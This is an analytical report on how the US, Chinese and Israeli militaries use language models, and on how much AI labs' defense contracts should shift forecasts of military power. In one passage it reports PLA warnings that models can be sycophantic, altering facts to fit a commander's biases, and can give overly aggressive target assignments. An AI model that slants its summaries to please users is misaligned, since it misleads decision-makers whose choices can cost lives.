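Defenders of the current arrangement reply that a chatbot can't become a weapon without anyone noticing. Jonathan Hudgins, the Google manager and reserve officer, says in the AFCEA article that every new capability within a warfighting function goes through "a rigorous test and evaluation process, no matter what it is". He adds that commanders are keeping "the art of command" for humans. Google paid for the article, but the point is reasonable, since a military can buy trucks and missile carriers from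 the same supplier without treating the trucks as weapons.

However, the safeguards have a gap, because the department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required thorough testing and human judgment over the use of force only for weapon systems. A language model that summarizes evidence about a building isn't a weapon, although its summary may determine whether the building becomes a target. Human approval doesn't distinguish administrative from combat use either, because a model can do combat work even when a person makes every final decision.

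Pressure for speed could also weaken testing. In the January memo, Hegseth grouped testing and certification with policies that "inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not fixed by law. He also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of public release. Security tests of ChatGPT for unclassified work took months, so 30 days is probably too short to test each new model thoroughly for combat. The memo doesn't abolish weapons testing, and nobody has shown that the board has waived a test for a targeting tool.

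### What would show a link?

The order in which uses arrived is the easiest evidence to check.

| Model or software | Operations and intelligence | Office work | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Palantir's platform, announced November 2024 | Never on GenAI.mil | Operations |
| ChatGPT and Grok | In use on Maven by early September 2026, probably for months | GenAI.mil, 31 August 2026 | Probably operations |
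| Gemini | Agreement for classified networks, by 1 May 2026 | GenAI.mil, December 2025 | Office, by these dates |
| Maven in the Marine Corps | Battle software approved March 2025 | Routine reports, from July 2026 | Operations |

The date for ChatGPT and Grok is an inference. Michael said on 10 September that Maven had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago" and that its users had tried both replacements. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) supports the same order. It reported in May that the department had first deployed tools from OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, for "military scenarios", and that the new agreements let it expand their use to everyday operations.

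Claude's case shows that combat use can happen without GenAI.mil, which opened a year after the Palantir partnership. But combat use may not have come before all office use, because the Air Force's chatbot, NIPRGPT, came out five months before the partnership. Nothing suggests that NIPRGPT led to the partnership.

A stronger test would check whether people who start new combat projects are more likely than others in the department to have used GenAI.mil, the office portal. By Mazol's count, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people, or about 57%, had used it by September, so we would expect about 57% of founders to have used it even if it had no effect. A share of 60% would therefore be little evidence of a link, while 95% would be worth explaining. Even 95% might only show that people who like new software try it in both office and combat work.

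Comparing similar units would help separate the effect of the portal from that of enthusiasm. The Army blocked NIPRGPT in April 2025, about eight months before the Air Force shut it down. If office use encourages combat use, proposals for new combat tools during those months should have risen more in Air Force units than in Army units, relative to each group's earlier record. The comparison would be rough, because soldiers had other chatbots. Combat tools that began as office agents, or that reused an office project's data and approvals, would be more direct evidence.

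Outsiders are losing some of the information they would need for such tests. In September President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's new website names only two leaders and that spokespeople declined to confirm who runs Maven. Reporters can't easily get the missing information through Freedom of Information Act requests, because Maven has been exempt from them since soon after the Google controversy, according to a Lawfare review of Manson's book.

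## Do other militaries use language models in the same way?

China's armed forces use language models in their hospitals and probably in their offices, and Israel's reportedly use them to analyze intercepted conversations. Neither military publishes usage figures like the Pentagon's, so their mix of uses is harder to judge than America's. But the military balance is relative, so American use alone can't show that it has shifted.

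### What China's military has asked for

The best evidence of use in China comes from medicine. By March 2025, a general hospital under the Central Theater Command, which is responsible for defending Beijing, had authorized doctors to get suggested treatment plans from R1, according to The Independent's *China reportedly using DeepSeek AI model to support its military*. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1 that January. FDD (2025), a think tank in Washington, relays a report that the military also used DeepSeek for personnel management. Both uses are administrative, although errors in treatment plans can do more harm than errors in memos.

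Most of the evidence for other uses comes from tenders, in which China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) invites companies to bid for work. The two 2025 tenders in the table come from *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an analysis by McFaul and Bresnick, researchers at Georgetown's CSET. The others come from *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), an account of a congressional investigation by the news agency IANS. The right-hand column is an inference from the purpose of the work.

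| Date | What the PLA asked for | Class of use |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM models, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on a military office network | Probably administrative use |
| March 2025 | A cyber training range with DeepSeek supporting "intelligent attack" | Practice for operational support or combat use |
| August 2025 | A DeepSeek system to translate, draft documents, analyze flight paths and compare images | Mostly operational support |
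| January 2026 | Servers for a command system, able to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen | Operational support or combat use |
| May 2026 | Four families of models on an internal network, to write software and build agents | Depends on what the software does |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records | Administrative use |

McFaul and Bresnick also found tenders for DeepSeek tools to command groups of uncrewed vehicles and to support propaganda and "psychological attack". The range of tasks is much like the Pentagon's list from 2024.

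Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of use by office work, intelligence and command. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers more than 9,000 AI-related tenders from 2023 and 2024, but doesn't count them by task because some gave too little detail and others covered several tasks at once, as the August 2025 system does. It also focuses on command, intelligence and targeting, so it can't show how much the PLA wanted AI for office work.

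*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, gives the closest thing to a count. Haver's team found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in Chinese military and defense industry purchasing records. Only three were likely purchases, or attempts to purchase, for intelligence work, and another 15 were plausible but unconfirmed. Many records don't state a purpose, so we can't assume that all the rest were for office work.

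The three likely cases also have little to do with targeting. One buyer wanted to collect and translate material from the internet and write reports on it. Another wanted early warning of infectious diseases, and a shipbuilding research institute wanted tools to process documents for a model used in technical intelligence. This is intelligence work, but much of it resembles clerical work.

### How much of it is in use?

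A tender shows what a military wanted, but not whether the military received it. Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese papers, patents and purchasing records in 2025 and could not establish whether all the products existed, according to its report in BusinessWorld. The congressional investigators identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Probasco and colleagues note that most of the tenders they studied had small budgets and short schedules, often three to six months, which suggests experiments rather than equipment for the whole force.

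Some models have probably gone into service. Haver judged that the PLA was likely using DeepSeek for intelligence, because TRS, a Chinese contractor, said it had supplied a model built on DeepSeek. TRS sells these products, so it has an interest in looking successful. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, October 2025) found that some pilot projects were under way but called adoption "nascent". It also found that Chinese police mostly used DeepSeek for drafting documents and other basic tasks, much as Pentagon staff use GenAI.mil.

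A team at Xi'an Technological University in China said that its DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. Even if it is accurate, it shows only the system's speed, not whether a commander would win more battles by following its advice.

Others in the PLA are more doubtful. According to Cheung and Lau, experts at its artillery and air defense academy warned that R1 is too large for small drones and that V3, another DeepSeek model, sometimes gives risky advice, such as overly aggressive target assignments. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the PLA's official newspaper warned in June 2026 about models that alter facts to suit a user's biases. For example, a commander who already expects the enemy in the north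 could get a summary that leaves out signs of movement in the south.

### Israel's intercepted conversations

Israel's best-documented language model was designed for intelligence, not office work. In March 2025, an investigation by the Guardian and two Israeli publications found that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for military intelligence, was developing the model. The unit's engineers trained it on millions of Arabic conversations collected through surveillance of Palestinians, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*.

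The Jerusalem Post reported that the unit wanted a chatbot that could answer questions about the people it monitors. Its analysts needed a model that understood spoken Palestinian and Lebanese dialects, but commercial models learn mostly from written text on the internet. With the chatbot, an analyst who now searches thousands of calls for a name could instead ask who had discussed a certain journey that week. This could be operational support or combat use, depending on the question.

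The evidence that the project existed is fairly good. A former military intelligence technologist who said he had overseen it described part of it in a public talk, according to the Irish Examiner's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*. Arab News' *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like AI tool targeting Palestinians, says investigation* (2025) reported that three Israeli security sources also confirmed the tool's existence. But all four outlets were covering the same investigation, so they don't corroborate each other. The accounts described a tool still in development, so they are weaker evidence that analysts relied on it during the war in Gaza.

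The evidence that commercial models have been used in war is second-hand. Heidy Khlaaf, the lead author of *Mind the Gap*, said that Israel's military had used models such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 to translate and transcribe intercepted Palestinian communications. In remarks relayed by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, she added that the process automatically put people on target lists "purely based on keywords".

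If that account is right, translation was part of combat use. Suppose a model mistranslates a slang word for a parcel as "weapon". In a news digest, the error would only confuse a reader. In a translated phone call, it could cause a keyword filter, a much simpler program than the language model, to put the caller on a target list.

These uses are separate from Lavender and Gospel, the older Israeli systems that recommend targets. Those systems aren't general-purpose language models, so their record in Gaza isn't evidence of what such models added. Probasco and colleagues list Ukraine's Delta system alongside Maven and Lavender as AI that supports military decisions, but that doesn't establish whether Delta uses a language model.

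### How the forces compare

The table rates the strength of the public evidence for each class of use, not the amount of use.

| Force | Administrative use | Operational support | Combat use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strong: official user counts and accounts from staff | Strong: statements by officials and suppliers | Fairly strong: officials confirm that Maven's users had Claude, but the details of targeting come mostly from anonymous sources |
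| China | Good for hospitals, moderate for offices | Moderate: tenders and a supplier's claim | Weak: tenders and research |
| Israel | Little public information | Fairly good that an in-house model existed, weaker for commercial models | Weak: a second-hand account |

The differences between these militaries partly reflect where the information about each one comes from. The Pentagon publicizes its office portal, researchers who study China read purchasing notices, and reporters who cover Israel investigate surveillance. An Israeli officer may well use a chatbot for leave requests, but newspapers wouldn't investigate that. These sources therefore don't show that Israel uses language models mainly for intelligence while the United States uses them mainly for paperwork.

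### If both sides save a fifth of their staff time

Equal savings in staff time on both sides don't change the balance of power by themselves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two rivals can each plan 80 strikes a day, and that language models then cut the staff time per plan by 20%. Each can now plan 100 strikes a day with the same staff, since 80 / 0.8 = 100.

| What happens | A's strikes per day | B's strikes per day | A relative to B |
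|---|---|---|---|
| Both use all the saved time for planning strikes | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| B spends half of the saved time on extra briefings | 100 | 90 | 1.11 |
| B gives the tool to only half of its planners | 100 | 90 | 1.11 |
| B has enough missiles for only 85 strikes a day | 100 | 85 | 1.18 |
| Neither has missiles for more than 80 | 80 | 80 | 1.00 |

In the middle three rows, A gains an advantage even though both sides have the same model and it saves them the same share of time on each plan. The advantage comes from how B uses the time, how widely B adopts the tool, or how many missiles B has. In the last row, the model saves both sides time but changes nothing on the battlefield.

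Even when the ratio stays at 1.00, faster planning on both sides could favor the side that can replace its missiles sooner, or an attacker who hopes to win before the defender's allies arrive.

The same model may also help a weak staff more than a strong one. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. Suppose A's officers notice 80 of every 100 problems in a plan and B's notice 60. If a model catches half the problems that each side misses, A's total rises to 90 and B's to 80, and A's lead shrinks from 33% to about 13%. But weaker officers may also be worse at noticing the model's mistakes, so the gap could shrink by less, or even widen.

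### Which gains can a rival copy?

A rival can probably get a model for office work much sooner than it can copy a secret combat system. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the trained model and run it. A military can therefore use one on an isolated network without sending its questions to the developer. It also doesn't need the developer's continued cooperation, whereas the Pentagon spent months replacing Claude after falling out with Anthropic. American forces can use open-weight models too. OpenAI's have drawn interest from the US military and its contractors, according to a note on the page for CSET's *The AI arms race's sneakiest tactic* (2026).

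Keeping a model closed doesn't fully protect its abilities either. In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), carried by AsiaOne, Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found that Chinese military researchers have trained their own models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. In one case, researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyber unit wanted help with military source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to run entirely on military networks. The case shows that useful office skills can be copied, but GPT-3.5 was already old when they published in 2025, so the case doesn't show that China had matched the best American models.

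A system like Maven would take longer to copy because it depends on things that don't come with a downloaded model: secret sensor data, connections to the units that carry out strikes, and years of adjustment by the people who use it.

But some combat abilities come from the model itself and can spread as quickly as office skills. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that an American AI developer tested Zhipu's newest open-weight model in September. The developer found that it could build complete cyber exploits, programs that attack flaws in software, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee's chairman wants to restrict Chinese models, which is a reason to check the claim, but the US standards agency NIST also called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model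 for cyber work so far. So an advantage in cyberattacks that comes only from having a better model could disappear within months.

A military also needs chips to run the models. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips for research with DeepSeek and Qwen, according to McFaul and Bresnick. That might be enough for a research team, but not for a chat service with a million users. The PLA also buys Chinese-made chips, and outsiders don't know how many chips it has in total. Two militaries with equal access to a model would still use it unequally if one could run it for ten times as many people.

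The time a rival needs to catch up can matter as much as the size of the gain. Suppose office tools make a force 2% stronger, while a secret targeting system makes it 5% stronger. If a rival matches the office gain in one year and the targeting gain in five, the targeting system gives a larger and longer advantage. But the rival may download the office model in a day and still need five years to change how its staff work, in which case the office advantage would last as long as the targeting one.

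Administrative gains therefore probably cancel out sooner when they come from the model alone, as with faster drafting or translation. They can last when they depend on clean data, trained staff and commanders willing to drop unnecessary approvals. A secret combat system may keep its advantage longer, but an enemy can reduce its value without copying it, for example by setting out decoys. The enemy may also have a secret system. One Chinese tender that Probasco and colleagues found was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone built it.

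## How much should a lab's defense ties change a forecast?

A new contract between a frontier lab and a defense ministry should barely change a forecast of who would win a war, because almost any large military would sign one by now, whether or not language models were about to make it stronger. Events that would be rare unless the balance of power was about to shift should change the forecast much more.

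Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that, within ten years, language models will give either the United States or China a clear advantage over the other in a war. In the calculations below, "shift" means this outcome, and the probabilities are illustrative.

### The likelihood ratio

The diagnostic value of an observation is how much more likely it is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Statisticians measure it with the likelihood ratio:

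**likelihood ratio = chance of the observation if a shift is coming / chance of the observation if no shift is coming**

A ratio of 1 means the observation carries no information. A higher ratio should raise the forecaster's estimate, and a lower one should reduce it. To calculate the new estimate, the forecaster converts the old one to odds, multiplies by the ratio and converts the result back to a probability. An estimate of 20%, for example, is 20 chances for and 80 against, so the odds are 0.25.

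Suppose large lab contracts are 95% likely if a shift is coming and 85% likely if not. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.28 and the estimate from 20% to only about 22%.

An observation that is 50% likely if a shift is coming and 10% likely if not has a ratio of 5, which raises the odds to 1.25 and the estimate to about 56%. It changes the forecast much more than contracts do because it would seldom happen without a shift, even though contracts are the more likely of the two to be seen if a shift is coming.

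Labs and militaries would almost certainly be working together if AI were about to transform war, but a forecaster also has to ask how likely the same contracts would be if nothing much were about to change.

The absence of large contracts would be more informative than their presence. With the same numbers, a forecaster who saw none would divide 5% by 15% to get a likelihood ratio of one third, which would lower the estimate from 20% to about 8%.

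### Why contracts have a low ratio

A lab's defense contracts should change a forecast only slightly, because nearly every large institution is buying language models. Civilian US agencies, including the Treasury, the Office of Personnel Management and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, have used Claude. A defense ministry with three million staff would have good reasons to buy the same tools even if they gave no advantage in combat.

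Large contracts may be less than 85% likely without a shift, since some militaries distrust foreign or commercial software. If they were only 50% likely, the estimate would rise to just 32%. A contract would have been better evidence in 2020, when few organizations of any kind bought language models.

General-purpose technologies tend to take a long time to affect military power, so a lab's current defense contracts may be more relevant to a forecast for 2046 than to one for 2028.

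### Which ties are more informative?

Some defense contracts are better evidence than the average. If armed forces struggle to replace a model during a war, they probably value what it does. The Department of Defense had planned to remove Claude by the end of August but finished only around the start of October. The removal was delayed because Claude was built into several systems, according to a BBC report relayed by the Korean journalist 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

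Suppose a removal this slow is 60% likely if a shift is coming and 40% likely if not, since any change to a classified system needs security tests even without a shift. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises the estimate from 20% to 27%. That increase is larger than an ordinary contract justifies, but still small. It should perhaps be even smaller, because Maven, the system closest to combat, changed models months before the rest.

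Contract terms written for combat are another possible exception. Hegseth said that the department "will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. But his rule covers every supplier, including those whose models draft memos, so it is evidence of what the department wants to be free to do rather than what a particular model does.

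A contract for a specific combat task is better evidence. In January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's spoken or typed orders into instructions for a fleet of uncrewed vehicles, a task well suited to language models. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed one of the organizations behind the contest, wanted people to command "through plain language" instead of clicking through menus, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026).

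OpenAI's part in the contest is narrow, though. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice report, describes a successful entry that plans to use an OpenAI model to translate voice commands into machine-readable instructions. OpenAI's role does not include operating the drones or controlling weapons, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Provides Voice Command AI for Pentagon Drone Swarm Competition* (2026). The Decoder reported that xAI, by contrast, was working on a whole project.

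Anthropic also submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the department over autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). If three competing labs all pursued the same prize, any one lab's entry is weak evidence, and the department's decision to offer the prize is more informative.

Annett and Giordano give the labs' ties much more weight. They argue that the plan to put models such as Grok on military networks "signifies a reconfiguration of decision-making authority", because AI will filter what commanders know before they act. They may be right, but a plan to install a model doesn't show that commanders will rely on it. Records of commanders making different decisions because of a model would be much stronger evidence.

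### Better signposts, ranked

The best signposts are hard to produce unless the technology helps, or require whoever produces them to give up something valuable. Most concern how forces organize and fight. This fits Black's view in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) that organization, culture and doctrine will help determine whether AI disrupts the military balance.

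The table ranks six signposts, with lab contracts for comparison. The percentages are guesses, and the order matters more than the exact values.

| Signpost | Chance if a shift is coming | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | An estimate of 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps a force beat capable opponents in repeated exercises | 40% | 5% | 8 | 67% |
| A force keeps up a much faster tempo for months | 30% | 5% | 6 | 60% |
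| Rivals make costly changes to their war plans | 40% | 10% | 4 | 50% |
| Headquarters shrink and do as much as before | 45% | 15% | 3 | 43% |
| Doctrine changes to suit AI | 60% | 30% | 2 | 33% |
| New units form around AI | 75% | 50% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Large lab contracts | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 22% |

A forecaster who saw several of these events shouldn't simply multiply their ratios, because some of the events cause others. For instance, a headquarters might shrink because doctrine had changed.

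Exercises come first because the opponent is trying to win. A good test has to let the opponent jam data links and plant false reports, and the same force should fight both with and without the language model. The exercise also needs many rounds, because if a force wins five of ten without the model and seven of ten with it, the difference could easily be luck.

Many military exercises are not tests of this kind. In December 2025, for example, artillery soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, took part in Ivy Sting III, a dry-fire exercise that helped demonstrate new command software. The U.S. Army also warns in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* that models are only as good as the data they can take in.

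Two of Hegseth's plans could produce better evidence. He promised quarterly "combat labs" in which forces would fight each other, according to The Rio Times' *Inside America’s $1.5T A.I. War Plan*. A project called Swarm Forge is supposed to test new ways of fighting "with and against AI-enabled capabilities", as quoted in Shephard Media's *US pledges to become “AI-first warfighting force*. The results will be useful to outsiders only if the department also publishes the failures.

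A faster tempo over several months is nearly as good a signpost. Planning, repairs, supply and munitions all have to keep up, so speeding up one step isn't enough. The Iran war did not provide this evidence, since US forces hit fewer targets per day after the first 12 days, though they were also running short of targets. But a forecaster can see this signpost only once a war is under way.

Rivals' plans are useful evidence because rivals have spies and a strong reason to judge the military value of language models correctly. If China studied American operations and then bought many more decoys, moved its missile launchers more often and buried its command posts, it would be spending heavily to counter something. Outsiders might struggle to tell whether that was language models, drones or ordinary missiles. An article expressing worry in a Chinese military newspaper should count for much less,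 because it costs almost nothing to print.

Officers seldom give up staff unless they trust that the work will still get done, so a smaller headquarters is evidence of that trust. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that the 200-year-old Napoleonic model American staffs still follow is too slow and leaves them vulnerable to Chinese cyberattacks, jamming and long-range strikes. It compares three designs for smaller staffs that use AI and finds that the Adaptive design holds up best. But this is a proposal, and hardly any headquarters have yet followed the example of the XVIII Airborne Corps's 20-person targeting cell. Budget cuts can also shrink a headquarters, so a forecaster should check that the smaller staff handles as many decisions as the old one.

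Changes in doctrine commit a military to training its officers differently, but it can revise a manual long before it fights differently. Burdette and his RAND colleagues recommend using AI to support large numbers of weapons, deception, decisions by local units and resilience against cyberattacks. A manual that reorganized operations along these lines would be better evidence than one that only praised AI or mentioned it more often.

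New units rank last of the six because a defense secretary can create them with an order. The war in Ukraine has also given every large military a reason to form drone units, regardless of what that military expects from AI.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command as a test case

The most prominent example of a new organization built around AI is the Autonomous Warfare Command, a planned US headquarters for drones and robotic weapons that a four-star officer will lead. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 and said the robotic revolution had "enormous implications for equipment, doctrine, organization" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The military departments are also introducing new career paths for people who operate autonomous systems. The Army created its own autonomy command two days after Hegseth's announcement (Demarest, 2026, *Army creates autonomy command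 amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*), and each of the other services is to set up a matching headquarters (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Project Agincourt, the team building the command, set out the schedule in a one-page memo of 30 November. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports the main deadlines. The team must discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of December, and the Pentagon must send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027.

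At this stage, the plan should get roughly the 1.5 ratio that the table lists for new units, which would raise an estimate from 20% to 27%. Creating a new combatant command requires an act of Congress. The memo says that Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass one, so the command could open on time with few powers of its own.

Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the command measures its success by how fast a battlefield problem gets a solution that troops can use widely. Speed is a better measure than finished paperwork, but it doesn't show whether the solution works against a strong enemy. A unit could receive a new drone in three weeks and find that the enemy can jam it.

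Two former officials were skeptical. One told Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future*, to "expect a fiasco financially", and the other expected institutional inertia to be an obstacle. Both spoke before the November memo, when the Pentagon had released few details.

Language models have only a supporting role in what the department has published so far. The memo's mission statement refers to cheap "unmanned capabilities" and "persistent combat power", but not to language models. They are most likely to be used in the software from the $100 million contest, which lets one person direct a mixed fleet. Max Strasiser, Project Agincourt's chief operating officer, also manages the Pentagon's unmanned systems and promoted the software in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

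A supporting role could still matter. Suppose a unit has 200 operators who can each control one drone. If a language model lets each operator direct ten, the unit can use 2,000, provided it owns that many and the enemy doesn't cut the radio links. But other software has to fly the drones, avoid collisions and recognize targets. The command is therefore better evidence about the future of autonomous weapons than about the importance of ties between AI labs and the military.

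### Dull uses and repeated news

Dismissing the labs' defense ties because their visible uses are dull would be a mistake. If the Pentagon hides its combat uses and publicizes its office work, outsiders will mostly see office work whether or not the balance of power is about to shift. Toh and Ayoub note that the military's inventories of its AI are secret, although unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects as of 2023.

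Suppose that outsiders would see mostly administrative uses 90% of the time if a shift in the balance of power is coming, and 95% of the time if not. The likelihood ratio is about 0.95, so seeing mostly administrative uses lowers the estimated chance of a shift only from 20% to 19%. This is even weaker evidence than contracts. Administrative use may also prepare a military for combat use by cleaning up its data and training its staff, which is another reason not to lower the estimate further.

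Counting one event several times causes the opposite error. In October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) repeated the report in Guatemala, as did 정 in South Korea. A forecaster who gave the slow removal a likelihood ratio of 1.5 should move from 20% to 27%. Someone who treated the three articles as separate evidence would multiply the odds by 1.5 three times and reach 46%.

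Forecasters can make the same error with contracts by counting one agreement several times. OpenAI's June 2025 agreement led to a government notice, a company announcement, several news stories and, a year later, a lawsuit over the contract papers. The matching agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI came from the same effort to buy frontier models, so they add little evidence. Treating the four agreements as independent would raise the estimate to 28% instead of about 22%.

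A later report can still contain new evidence. The contract papers, unlike the company's announcement, mentioned work on "autonomous systems". A forecaster should estimate how likely that detail would be with and without a shift, and leave the contract itself out of the calculation.

### What else the ties may indicate

Lab contracts may be better evidence for other forecasts, such as whether the state will come to depend on a few companies. Suppose large contracts are 95% likely if the state will become dependent and 60% likely if it will keep a wide choice of suppliers. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so an estimate of 20% would rise to 28%. The same contracts raised the estimate of a military shift to only 22%.

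There is some evidence that the military depends on a few companies. Toh and Ayoub found that the Pentagon increasingly directs its AI spending to a handful of companies, and that Palantir and the drone maker Anduril have increased their share of defense revenue faster than most comparable contractors. Defense One quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. If the military retires those systems, leaving Palantir will become harder.

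But the department has also been looking for more suppliers. Generals began calling small AI companies after it expelled Anthropic, according to *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026). By May, the department had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks.

The ties may also give companies more influence over policy. Toh and Ayoub report that industry leaders are taking a larger part in decisions about buying, testing and overseeing technologies in which they have a financial stake. In September Hegseth announced Project Meridian, which is supposed to identify the technologies the military will need in future wars. Its directors include Elon Musk, whose company supplies Grok, and Anduril's co-founder Palmer Luckey. Turse argues that this creates many conflicts of interest, because defense contractors will help plan what the military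 buys.

Governments can also gain power over the labs. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing its terms, and a federal appeals court upheld one of the Pentagon's two designations of the company as a supply chain risk. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that 17 former officials from both parties asked the court in October to reconsider and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". A lab that fears the same treatment may drop limits on military use it would otherwise keep.
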